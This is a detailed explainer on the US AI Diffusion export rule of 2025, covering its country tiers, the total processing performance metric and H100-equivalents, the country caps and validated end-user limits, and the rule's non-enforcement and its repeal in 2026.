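# Compute caps and H100-equivalents in the US AI Diffusion rule

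## The AI Diffusion rule and why it limited chips by country

The AI Diffusion rule was a January 2025 US regulation that required a government license to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. It waived the license for 18 close allies, kept the near-ban on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and capped each remaining country's imports through 2027 at about the computing power of 50,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips.

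The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published the AI Diffusion rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced it. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and on November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the text through a new regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

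### Chip controls before 2025

An export control is a legal requirement to get a license before sending a listed item abroad. For AI chips, the requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It covers a chip's first shipment out of the United States, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. It can also cover chips that never pass through the United States, because a foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign plants make with US technology, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. BIS reviews each license application under a standing policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

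BIS first required licenses for AI chips in October 2022, but only for exports to China and certain blacklisted companies. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, extended the requirement to three lists of countries, called D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and D:1 and D:4 include much of Central Asia and the Middle East. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia now needed a license, while buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and India could import any number of H100s without one, unless they belonged to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

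According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials widened the controls because they worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad through cloud services, or using shell companies to build data centers in places that could still import chips. Licensing then proved slow. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration considered the deal a success but did not want to repeat the process country by country. The Diffusion rule was partly meant to replace such one-off negotiations with a standard procedure for bulk approvals.

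### The three tiers

BIS did not number its groups of countries. Analysts did, and their labels stuck.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had measures against the diversion of technology and their economies would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company in Tier 1 could buy chips without a license once it had certified, among other things, that it would not pass them on to companies outside the tier.

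Tier 3 was group D:5 plus Macau, which means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among others. The rule changed nothing for them, and applications met a presumption of denial. (BIS has since softened that for some chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, processors of the class of Nvidia's H200 can go to China and Macau after case-by-case review, on conditions that include a limit of half the volume of the same product that US customers receive.)

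Tier 2 contained all the remaining countries, a mixed group that included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, the UAE, Malaysia, and 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and Portugal. The rule would have replaced one licensing regime with another for the UAE, while India and Poland would have faced a cap for the first time. The table covers buyers headquartered in the country that receives the chips.

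| Destination | Before January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 allies, such as Germany and Japan | No license | No license, after a certification | No license |
| India, Poland | No license | License beyond small orders, up to the country cap | No license |
| Malaysia, Singapore | No license | License beyond small orders, up to the country cap | License |
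| Groups D:1 and D:4 outside Tier 3, including much of the Middle East | License | License beyond small orders, up to the country cap | License |
| China | License, presumption of denial | No change | License, with case-by-case review for some chips |

The Diffusion rule considered both where the chips were going and where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. A German data center with an Indian parent could not use the Tier 1 exemption. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company faced the same presumption of denial as a buyer in Beijing. An American cloud company could apply once for "universal" validated end user status and then equip data centers across Tier 2 without counting against any country's cap, as long as most of its computing power stayed in Tier 1. The headquarters test had applied to Chinese companies since November 2023, and the Diffusion rule extended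 the idea to all other companies.

### Why BIS limited quantity

The 2022 and 2023 controls were based on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service, which would call for a ban rather than a quota. For the rest of the world, BIS was concerned about large clusters, the thousands of linked chips needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Leading developers had been increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year, and BIS treated the amount of computation used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities. Universities and hospitals rarely buy enough chips to train such a model, so BIS could leave small purchases alone and ration only quantities that might add up to a frontier training run. It wanted the large clusters to be in "destinations that pose comparatively low risks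 of diversion or misuse".

Diversion was the first danger BIS listed in the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes the legal provisions. BIS argued that any export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. The preamble offers little evidence for chips, just a sentence citing "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. BIS did not estimate how many chips had been diverted. The headquarters test already required a license for such purchases, so a ceiling would mainly have helped against buyers who concealed their ownership or quietly resold chips, by limiting how many could be diverted from any one country. The White House summary of the rule also promised that it would thwart smuggling.

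Remote access is a less obvious reason for the caps in the preamble, but the officials Carnegie describes were clearly worried about it. A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 BIS had not treated supplying computing power over a network as an export. Export controls therefore did not bar a data center in a third country from serving Chinese customers. The Diffusion rule dealt with this by requiring chip buyers that used the Tier 1 exemption to certify that they would not, without permission, sell outsiders enough cloud access to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The caps would have addressed the same problem indirectly, since a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. So would the preference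 for American cloud companies, which, by Carnegie's account, officials wanted as gatekeepers.

Keeping Tier 2 behind the frontier was a stated aim, though BIS tended to phrase it as a permission, writing that the licensing policy would let users in these countries "develop any AI models short of the frontier". The White House spoke more bluntly of "keeping frontier training at home". BIS was most exact about this gap in its limits for "national" validated end users, companies that could win approval for large purchases in one named country. It set those limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS argued that the lag would give governments and developers time to understand each generation of models and work out safety measures before the largest clusters and the most valuable model files spread around the world. In the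 meantime, Tier 2 users would keep access to the best models through apps and programming interfaces, on which the rule placed no new restrictions.

That 12-month calculation applies to approved companies, and BIS gave no similar calculation for the country cap, which was the same for India as for Iceland. A uniform cap is a crude measure against smuggling because smuggling risk varies widely between countries. It makes more sense as a limit on cluster size, since the number of chips in a frontier training run does not depend on the host country's population.

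BIS also used the caps as an incentive. It expected them to push companies toward validated status, which carried security requirements, and it offered a higher cap to governments that gave assurances about protecting the technology. Only governments can give such assurances, which helps explain why BIS set the caps by country. Carnegie interpreted the rule as turning chips into a diplomatic tool, and it expected some of the affected governments to resent that.

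### From publication to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of administration, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. BIS wrote in the preamble that counting against the caps began the day the rule took effect, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. They never had to comply, because on May 13 BIS said in the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS said a formal repeal and a replacement would follow. Until then, the earlier rules remained in effect, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised its clients.

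The government gave two main reasons for rescinding the rule: its regulatory burden "would have stifled American innovation", and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The press release contains no estimate of the harm to innovation. The diplomatic complaint has more support, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from US partners and allies as well as from industry.

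Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule before its release, and Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Some of this was self-interest, as Carnegie observed, because the caps would have reduced these companies' sales. Their more serious argument was that Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and the United States would lose most of the world market. Biden officials had considered this and answered that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data center outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese buyers were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones. That was a fair description of January 2025, but US leverage would shrink as Chinese production grew. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, however, had urged the administration to go ahead, and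 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal* together with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term.

The May 2025 announcement did not change the text of the regulations, and the rule stayed on the books for 18 months while BIS declined to apply it. For the most advanced chips, the rule had moved the headquarters test, an existing license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, into its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia's best chips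 may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, though nobody could say how many. Moving the requirement also made it stricter. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that the relocated version applied regardless of what the exporter knew, whereas the 2023 version applied only when the exporter knew who the recipient was.

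BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule in a November 2026 regulation that mainly restricts overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other Tier 3 countries. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, on which the country caps depended, and the controls on model files. The new regulation also adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher risk of diversion. US companies are exempt from this requirement, subject to reporting. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, credits the regulation to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

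Two parts of the Diffusion rule remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which keeps the supply chain running by letting private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips without a license to develop, produce or store them. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Before 2025, that rule covered foreign-made AI chips only when they were bound for countries in the three D groups. Without this expansion, the new license requirements for Malaysia or Brazil would presumably not apply to many chips made in Taiwan.

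## How the rule measured computing power

The AI Diffusion rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a rating of a chip's peak speed. Exporters would have added up the TPP of every controlled chip in an order, and BIS would have counted the total against the destination country's cap. A figure like 790 million TPP is hard to picture, so analysts usually divided it by the TPP of one Nvidia H100 and gave the result in H100-equivalents.

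### The formula

TPP was not new in 2025. BIS introduced it in the 2023 update to the chip controls, where, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it replaced an earlier measure called "bits x TOPS". The definition from the Bureau of Industry and Security is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

Most of the computing in a neural network repeats one calculation, A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. MacTOPS is how many trillion of these multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula doubles MacTOPS to match the speed on their specification sheets.

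Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. In an example from BIS, a chip could reach a TPP of 4,800, one of the thresholds for its controls, by performing 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

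If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. BIS assumes that the peak speed is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its product literature, but it accepts only speeds for "dense" matrices. Nvidia also advertises speeds for "sparse" matrices, and these speeds can be twice as high because the chip skips some multiplications by zero.

The H100 peaks at 1,978.9 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying this by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,831, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The chip runs at half the speed at 16 bits, so multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP.

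### Converting the cap into chips

The country cap of 790 million TPP equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,831 TPP each. BIS most likely chose its limits as round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP, though it did not say so. Its limits for national validated end users are all exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, which is almost the rating of one H100. At that rating, they equal 40,000 chips for early 2025 and 320,000 for 2027. The country cap is close to 50,000 times the same number, and the small-order exception is close to 1,700 times.

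Newer chips have higher ratings, so the same allowance covers fewer of them. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Chips within the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | No limit, because the chip is below the control threshold |
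| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,831 | 3,350 | About 49,900 |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,831 | 4,800 | About 49,900 |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 8,000 | About 21,900 |
| GB300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 8,000 | About 13,200 |

The GB300's TPP of 60,000 comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates it at about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and half that at 16 bits, and either figure would give a TPP of 40,000. The rule counts the highest value, so each GB300 uses 60,000 TPP of the cap even if its owner never runs a 4-bit calculation. Companies use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models and do most of their training at 8 or 16 bits. A country that used its whole allowance on GB300s would therefore get about a third less 8-bit or 16-bit computing than one that bought H100s or B200s.

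Converting to TPP also prevents the mistake of counting unlike chips as equals. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) describes 50,000 H100s as roughly "more than double" the compute behind GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 older A100 chips. But that is only the ratio of the chip counts. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so by peak speed the 50,000-H100 cap was more than six times the size of the GPT-4 cluster.

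### Whether the cap would have shrunk

Harithas argues that the cap was less generous than it looked because it would allow fewer chips as chips improved. The paper converts 50,000 H100s into 21,987 B200s, then 13,192 GB300s, and finally 6,373 hypothetical chips of 2027. These figures are slightly higher than the ones in the table because they start from a round 50,000. Harithas does not show the last step, but it can be reconstructed from the research group Epoch AI's finding that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, performance grows by a factor of 2^(2/1.9), or about 2.07, in two years, and 13,192 divided by 2.07 is 6,373.

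The hypothetical 2027 chip therefore has a TPP of about 124,000, and 6,373 of them have the same total TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, as 50,000 H100s. The totals match because each step calculates the number of chips by dividing the same total TPP by a higher rating per chip. The number of chips falls by a factor of nearly eight. Getting the same peak speed from fewer chips is normally an advantage, since they need less space, cabling and electricity.

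So the calculation does not support Harithas's conclusion that better hardware would end up "limiting the compute available to T2 nations in practice". Patel and colleagues are more accurate when they write that the rule would freeze a country's total. The country's share of the world's computing power would have fallen because the total elsewhere was growing. Harithas gives no figures for that growth, but BIS's limits for national validated end users suggest how fast the agency expected the largest clusters to grow. The limits rise eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The country cap of 790 million is a quarter larger than one such company's limit at the start of that period, but less than a sixth of the company's limit at the end.

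The cap could have shrunk in absolute terms if Nvidia had kept raising 4-bit speeds faster than 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, as it did with the GB300. A fixed amount of TPP would then have allowed less and less of the computing that developers use for training. The CSIS calculation does not isolate this effect. The size of the effect by 2027 depended on Nvidia's designs, and Harithas cautions that future gains might be larger or smaller than the trend.

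### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, and this is often the slower part when a language model writes text, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for roughly every word. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 43% faster. A country could therefore have had better chips for running models by filling its cap with H200s instead of H100s.

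The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is a more extreme case. The Diffusion rule counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, and the test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. The H100 has a density of 19.4. The H20 is about as large but has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it met neither condition. A Tier 2 country could therefore have imported any number of H20s without using any of its cap. These chips would have been poor for training a frontier model but quite good for running one, because their memory is faster than the H100's. BIS had designed the caps around training, which makes this gap less significant.

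TPP also does not measure the links between chips, which are important when thousands of chips train one model. The 2022 controls had limited these links, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its models on the H800. In 2023 BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, as the National Law Review reported, and this brought the H800 under the controls. Because TPP leaves out the links, 50,000 H100s in one building would have counted the same toward a country's cap as 50,000 scattered across a hundred universities, though only the single site would have made a practical cluster for frontier training.

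Advertised speeds are also higher than real ones. According to Patel and colleagues, nobody can get 1,979 trillion operations per second out of an H100, and the most it can sustain on repeated matrix multiplications is more than 25% lower. In practice, a full country cap of H100s would have delivered the equivalent of less than 600 million TPP. If every chip fell short by the same fraction, comparisons between chips would still hold, but a manufacturer that overstated its speeds more than others would have used up its customers' allowance faster. Patel and colleagues thought the rule might have the benefit of getting Nvidia and AMD to publish more realistic speeds. That might not have helped the companies' customers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters to calculate the theoretical maximum speed.

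The cloud company Oracle objected to the whole metric. In *America Last?*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), called TPP a term "made up out of thin air", which is unfair because TPP had been in the regulations for more than a year. Glueck's better argument concerns universal validated end users, who could place up to 7% of their total TPP in any one Tier 2 country. A company that installed more GPUs in the United States to run games or office software could have sent more abroad, whatever the exported chips were for. Glueck compares this to letting a company export more oranges because it uses more apples at home, and argues that if a certain number of GPUs in a country is dangerous, it should not become acceptable because the exporter has grown.

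This is a reasonable criticism of the percentage limits, but it does not apply to the country cap, which was a fixed amount. Glueck also complains that a chip's TPP is the same whatever it is used for, so a GPU screening bank transfers for money laundering counts as much as one training a frontier model. BIS had a practical reason to ignore use, because an owner can move a chip from one task to the other. Glueck replies that cloud companies own their GPUs and know exactly how customers use them, but BIS would then have had to rely on the companies' word about workloads that change all the time. Glueck also argues in the same post that developers can make up for weaker GPUs by adding more of them, which is much the same assumption that underlies adding up TPP.

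TPP's advantages are mostly practical. Anyone with a specification sheet can calculate it before a chip ships, and it puts chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google on one scale. Actual training speed depends on the model, the software and the network, so two engineers could measure the same cluster and get different results. Regulators can use TPP to calculate how much peak arithmetic capacity a shipment would add to a country, but it is a much rougher guide to how useful the chips will be.

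### TPP after the caps

BIS has continued to use the unit in 2026, sometimes with additions that address these weaknesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on chips for China and Macau in January, offers case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 easily meets both conditions. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, narrowly meets them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

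The bandwidth limit covers both memory inside the processor's package and separate memory chips on the circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot get around it by moving the memory. BIS no longer relies entirely on brochures. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, though it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. BIS set the volume limit, half of what US customers have received, in aggregate TPP, which for a single product is equivalent to counting chips.

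The November 2026 regulation that repealed the Diffusion rule measures rented computing power in TPP. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center if they know it will give companies from Tier 3 countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, or 200 GB300s, and less than half of what a single Tier 2 buyer could have imported each year under the small-order exception. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the TPP across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unit, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its Chinese customers among linked sites.

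## The country cap, what counted against it and how it could be raised

The country cap allowed each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP of advanced chips, about 49,900 H100-equivalents, in total from 2025 through 2027. A country that used all of it in 2025 would have had nothing left for the next two years. However, the cap applied only to purchases that needed an individual license, and buyers could get chips without one in several ways.

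### How BIS would have applied the cap

Under section 742.6(b)(10) of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have judged a license application by how much of the country's cap was left. It would have presumed approval while there was room and followed a "policy of denial" once the cap was full. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, interprets that policy as refusal in every case. Oddly, the wording for China is the softer "presumption of denial", which an applicant can in principle overcome. BIS probably did not mean to treat a capped country such as Poland more strictly than China, since the preamble also uses "presumption of denial" for large quantities.

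BIS described the cap as a limit on a country's "installed base", but planned to measure that base by adding up the TPP BIS had licensed. Licensed TPP could exceed the installed base if a company got a license and never bought the chips. To prevent that, BIS required a purchase order or firm contract with each application, generally licensed only the quantity in the order, and let most of these licenses expire after one year instead of the usual four. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. According to the preamble, chips would also stop counting once their owner lost, broke, moved or resold them. The binding text includes this provision only for national validated end users, and only companies with validated status had to report such losses under the rule.

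The rule's text is ambiguous about whether the cap limits a company from Tier 1 that builds in a Tier 2 country without validated status. One paragraph establishes a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in Tier 1, but the next applies the cap to all exports to Tier 2 countries. BIS said in its answers to common questions that licensed chips would count against the host country's cap if the buyer had no validated status. It did not say whether an American buyer could still get licenses once the cap was full.

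Those answers appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The page also had a "Country Allocation Dashboard", a table of each country's cap and the TPP licensed so far, which BIS promised to update from the purchase orders. Without it, a company could not have known whether its competitors had already used up the cap. The page says the count starts on January 1, 2025, while the preamble says January 13. BIS noted that the Federal Register version would prevail.

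BIS declined to set figures beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. It planned to review the caps every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. A company planning a data center in 2026 therefore could not have known how many chips it could add in 2028.

Some of the rule's filing requirements stayed in the regulations long after BIS stopped enforcing it. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, checked in August 2026, still included instructions for exporters to attach purchase orders and calculate TPP separately for each capped country.

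### What counted and what did not

Only chips that BIS licensed to companies without validated status counted against the cap. Small orders did not count, nor did chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, or sales to validated end users, who had their own limits. Gaming chips were also exempt, even if they exceeded the threshold, as long as the manufacturer had not designed or marketed them for data centers. Patel and colleagues note that exporters could ship these to Tier 2 without notifying BIS. Chips shipped under the manufacturing exception did not count either, so a factory that assembled servers for export would not have used any of its host country's allowance.

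The table follows an invented Tier 2 country, Arvenia, through 2026. It starts the year with its cap unused.

| Month | Order | TPP, millions | Route | Total against the cap, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A university buys 1,000 H100s | 15.8 | Small-order exception | 0 |
| March | A telecom company buys 10,000 H200s | 158.3 | License | 158.3 |
| April | A bank buys 2,000 H100s | 31.7 | License | 190.0 |
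| June | An American cloud company installs 20,000 B200s | 720.0 | Universal validated status | 190.0 |
| July | A software company buys 5,000 H20s | 11.8 | Below the control threshold | 190.0 |
| September | A local cloud company buys 10,000 GB300s | 600.0 | License | 790.0 |
| October | The telecom company applies for 5,000 more H200s | 79.2 | BIS refuses a license | 790.0 |
| December | The telecom company gains national validated status and buys the 5,000 H200s | 79.2 | National validated status | 790.0 |

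After September, the exact total is 789.97 million TPP, which leaves room for one more H100. The local cloud company took three-quarters of the country's allowance with a single order. BIS set no procedure for sharing a cap among buyers, so the first applicants could have taken all of it. Patel and colleagues point out that one cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, costing roughly $1 billion, would have used up the cap.

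By the end of the year, Arvenia has received about 1,617 million TPP, twice its cap. The cap therefore limited what companies without validated status could buy in bulk, not a country's total computing power. In Arvenia, it mainly restricts the telecom company until that company qualifies. BIS did not explain whether the 10,000 chips the telecom company bought in March would stop counting against the cap once the company had a separate limit.

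### The dispute over small orders

The small-order exception let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP in each calendar year, or 1,699 H100s. BIS would not have reviewed these purchases in advance, but the buyer had to certify that it was still within its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS beforehand. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

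BIS justified this light treatment by arguing that the exception covered quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That is a good argument about honest buyers, but smugglers can pool chips from many small purchases. Thirty buyers that each used their full allowance could have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country cap allowed in three years. The buyers would have needed separate owners, or a convincing way to hide that they shared one.

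Patel and colleagues called the exception a loophole for this reason. Defenders of the rule had pointed out that most orders were small enough to escape the licensing requirement. Patel and colleagues answered that many smugglers might also be buying in small quantities and could continue, though with "more of a paper trail". They expected the US government to struggle against networks of shell companies like those Huawei had used to obtain chips and chipmaking tools. They didn't estimate how much smuggling involved small orders.

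Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (RIN 0694-AJ90)* (2025) asked BIS to lower the limit but otherwise strongly supported the rule. It estimated that 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million. It suggested that the government's End-User Review Committee choose a new limit after weighing the smuggling risk against the burden on legitimate trade, and did not propose a number itself.

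Anthropic's examples of smuggling are weak support for lowering the limit on small orders. In one, a South Korean company helped send 53,000 banned American chips to China. The chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $230 each, so they were clearly not H100s. In another, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips, nearly ten times the value of the largest order that would count as small. The smugglers might have split their purchases if the rule had been in force, but the case is still better evidence for licensing large orders than for lowering the limit on small ones.

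The effect of the exception would also have depended on the country. In Malaysia, it would have added paperwork. Patel and colleagues observe that it would have loosened the controls in much of the Middle East and Central Asia, which already had a license requirement. BIS may have made a drafting error. The exception's terms make it available everywhere outside Tier 3, but BIS left it out of a separate list of exceptions that exporters could use for those regions.

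### Universal and national validated status

A company that wanted to build large data centers in Tier 2 would have done better to seek validated status than to compete for a share of the country cap. BIS created a program for validated data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion rule split it in two.

Universal status was open to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1. One approval covered data centers in any country outside Tier 3, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. The company then had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. There was no fixed limit on its TPP, but there were limits on where it could put its chips:

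- At least 75% of its computing power had to be in Tier 1.
- No more than 7% could be in any one Tier 2 country.
- If it was an American company, at least half had to be in the United States.

These shares covered all the controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A company that reached 7% in three Tier 2 countries would have had 4% left for all the others. The percentages favored very large companies. To install 720 million TPP in Arvenia within the 7% limit, the American cloud company would have needed at least 10,286 million TPP worldwide, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents.

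National status was open to companies from Tier 1 or Tier 2, but each approval covered only one country. The limit applied to each company separately, so two approved companies in the same country could each have used the full amount. It covered a company's total installed base, and BIS set the limit to rise over time.

| Period | Limit per company and country, millions of TPP | H100-equivalents, rounded |
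|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

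By the end of 2025, one approved company could have had twice as much computing power as the country cap allowed all unapproved companies together.

In return, both kinds of validated end user had to accept strict security conditions. They had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff, and meet the US government's standards for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Their server rooms could not have windows. National applicants also had to give BIS a list of their customers and show that they could prove their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

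A validated company needed separate authorization to train a model above the rule's control threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company from outside Tier 1. It did not need this authorization to run such models in Tier 2 or sell access to them. BIS was therefore willing to let Tier 2 clusters grow well beyond the country cap if it could control what their owners trained on them.

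### Raising the cap through government assurances

The United States could have raised a Tier 2 country's cap by "up to 100%", to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100-equivalents, if its government gave assurances about protecting advanced chips. BIS did not publish a list of required commitments. The rule requires only a commitment to protect chips in line with US national security interests, which Patel and colleagues understood as agreement on export controls and technology security. This vagueness would have given American negotiators discretion, but a foreign government could not have known in advance what would be enough.

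The Departments of State and Commerce were to lead the talks. Once the US government was satisfied, BIS would add the country to a list in the regulations. An exporter that wanted to sell beyond a country's cap could also prompt negotiations by saying so in its license application and giving BIS the contact details of the foreign officials responsible.

Agreements between governments also mattered for national validated status. Under the program's guidelines, a company in a Tier 2 country was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, although another passage in the rule says more loosely that officials "may" seek assurances first. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status and stop companies with universal status from operating in that country. BIS did not say whether one agreement could both raise a country's cap and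 make its companies eligible for national status. For an ambitious government, access to national status was potentially more valuable than a higher cap. Doubling the cap would have added 790 million TPP, while each company with national status could have had 5,064 million by 2027.

No country had received a higher cap by the summer of 2025. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the list checked on July 28, has no names under the heading for these countries. The empty list is weak evidence that governments rejected the offer, because they had only four months before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and after that they had nothing to gain from an agreement.

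Even a successful negotiation would have left a country in Tier 2. The research firm Rhodium Group found no route from Tier 2 to Tier 1 (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*). BIS could presumably have amended the Tier 1 list, and the preamble gives the criteria it used to choose those countries, but governments had no procedure for applying. Anthropic recommended creating one for countries with strong data center security and technology controls. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

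### The draft rule of March 2026

The Trump administration briefly considered using government agreements in a different way. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted regulations requiring US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The draft had no tiers, and the requirements depended on the size of the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules, shoots down reports* described the steps:

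- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a faster review.
- Larger orders would need preliminary approval before the license application, and buyers would have to disclose their business activities and might face inspections.
- Clusters of 200,000 GB300s or more, owned by one company in one country, would require security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI infrastructure.

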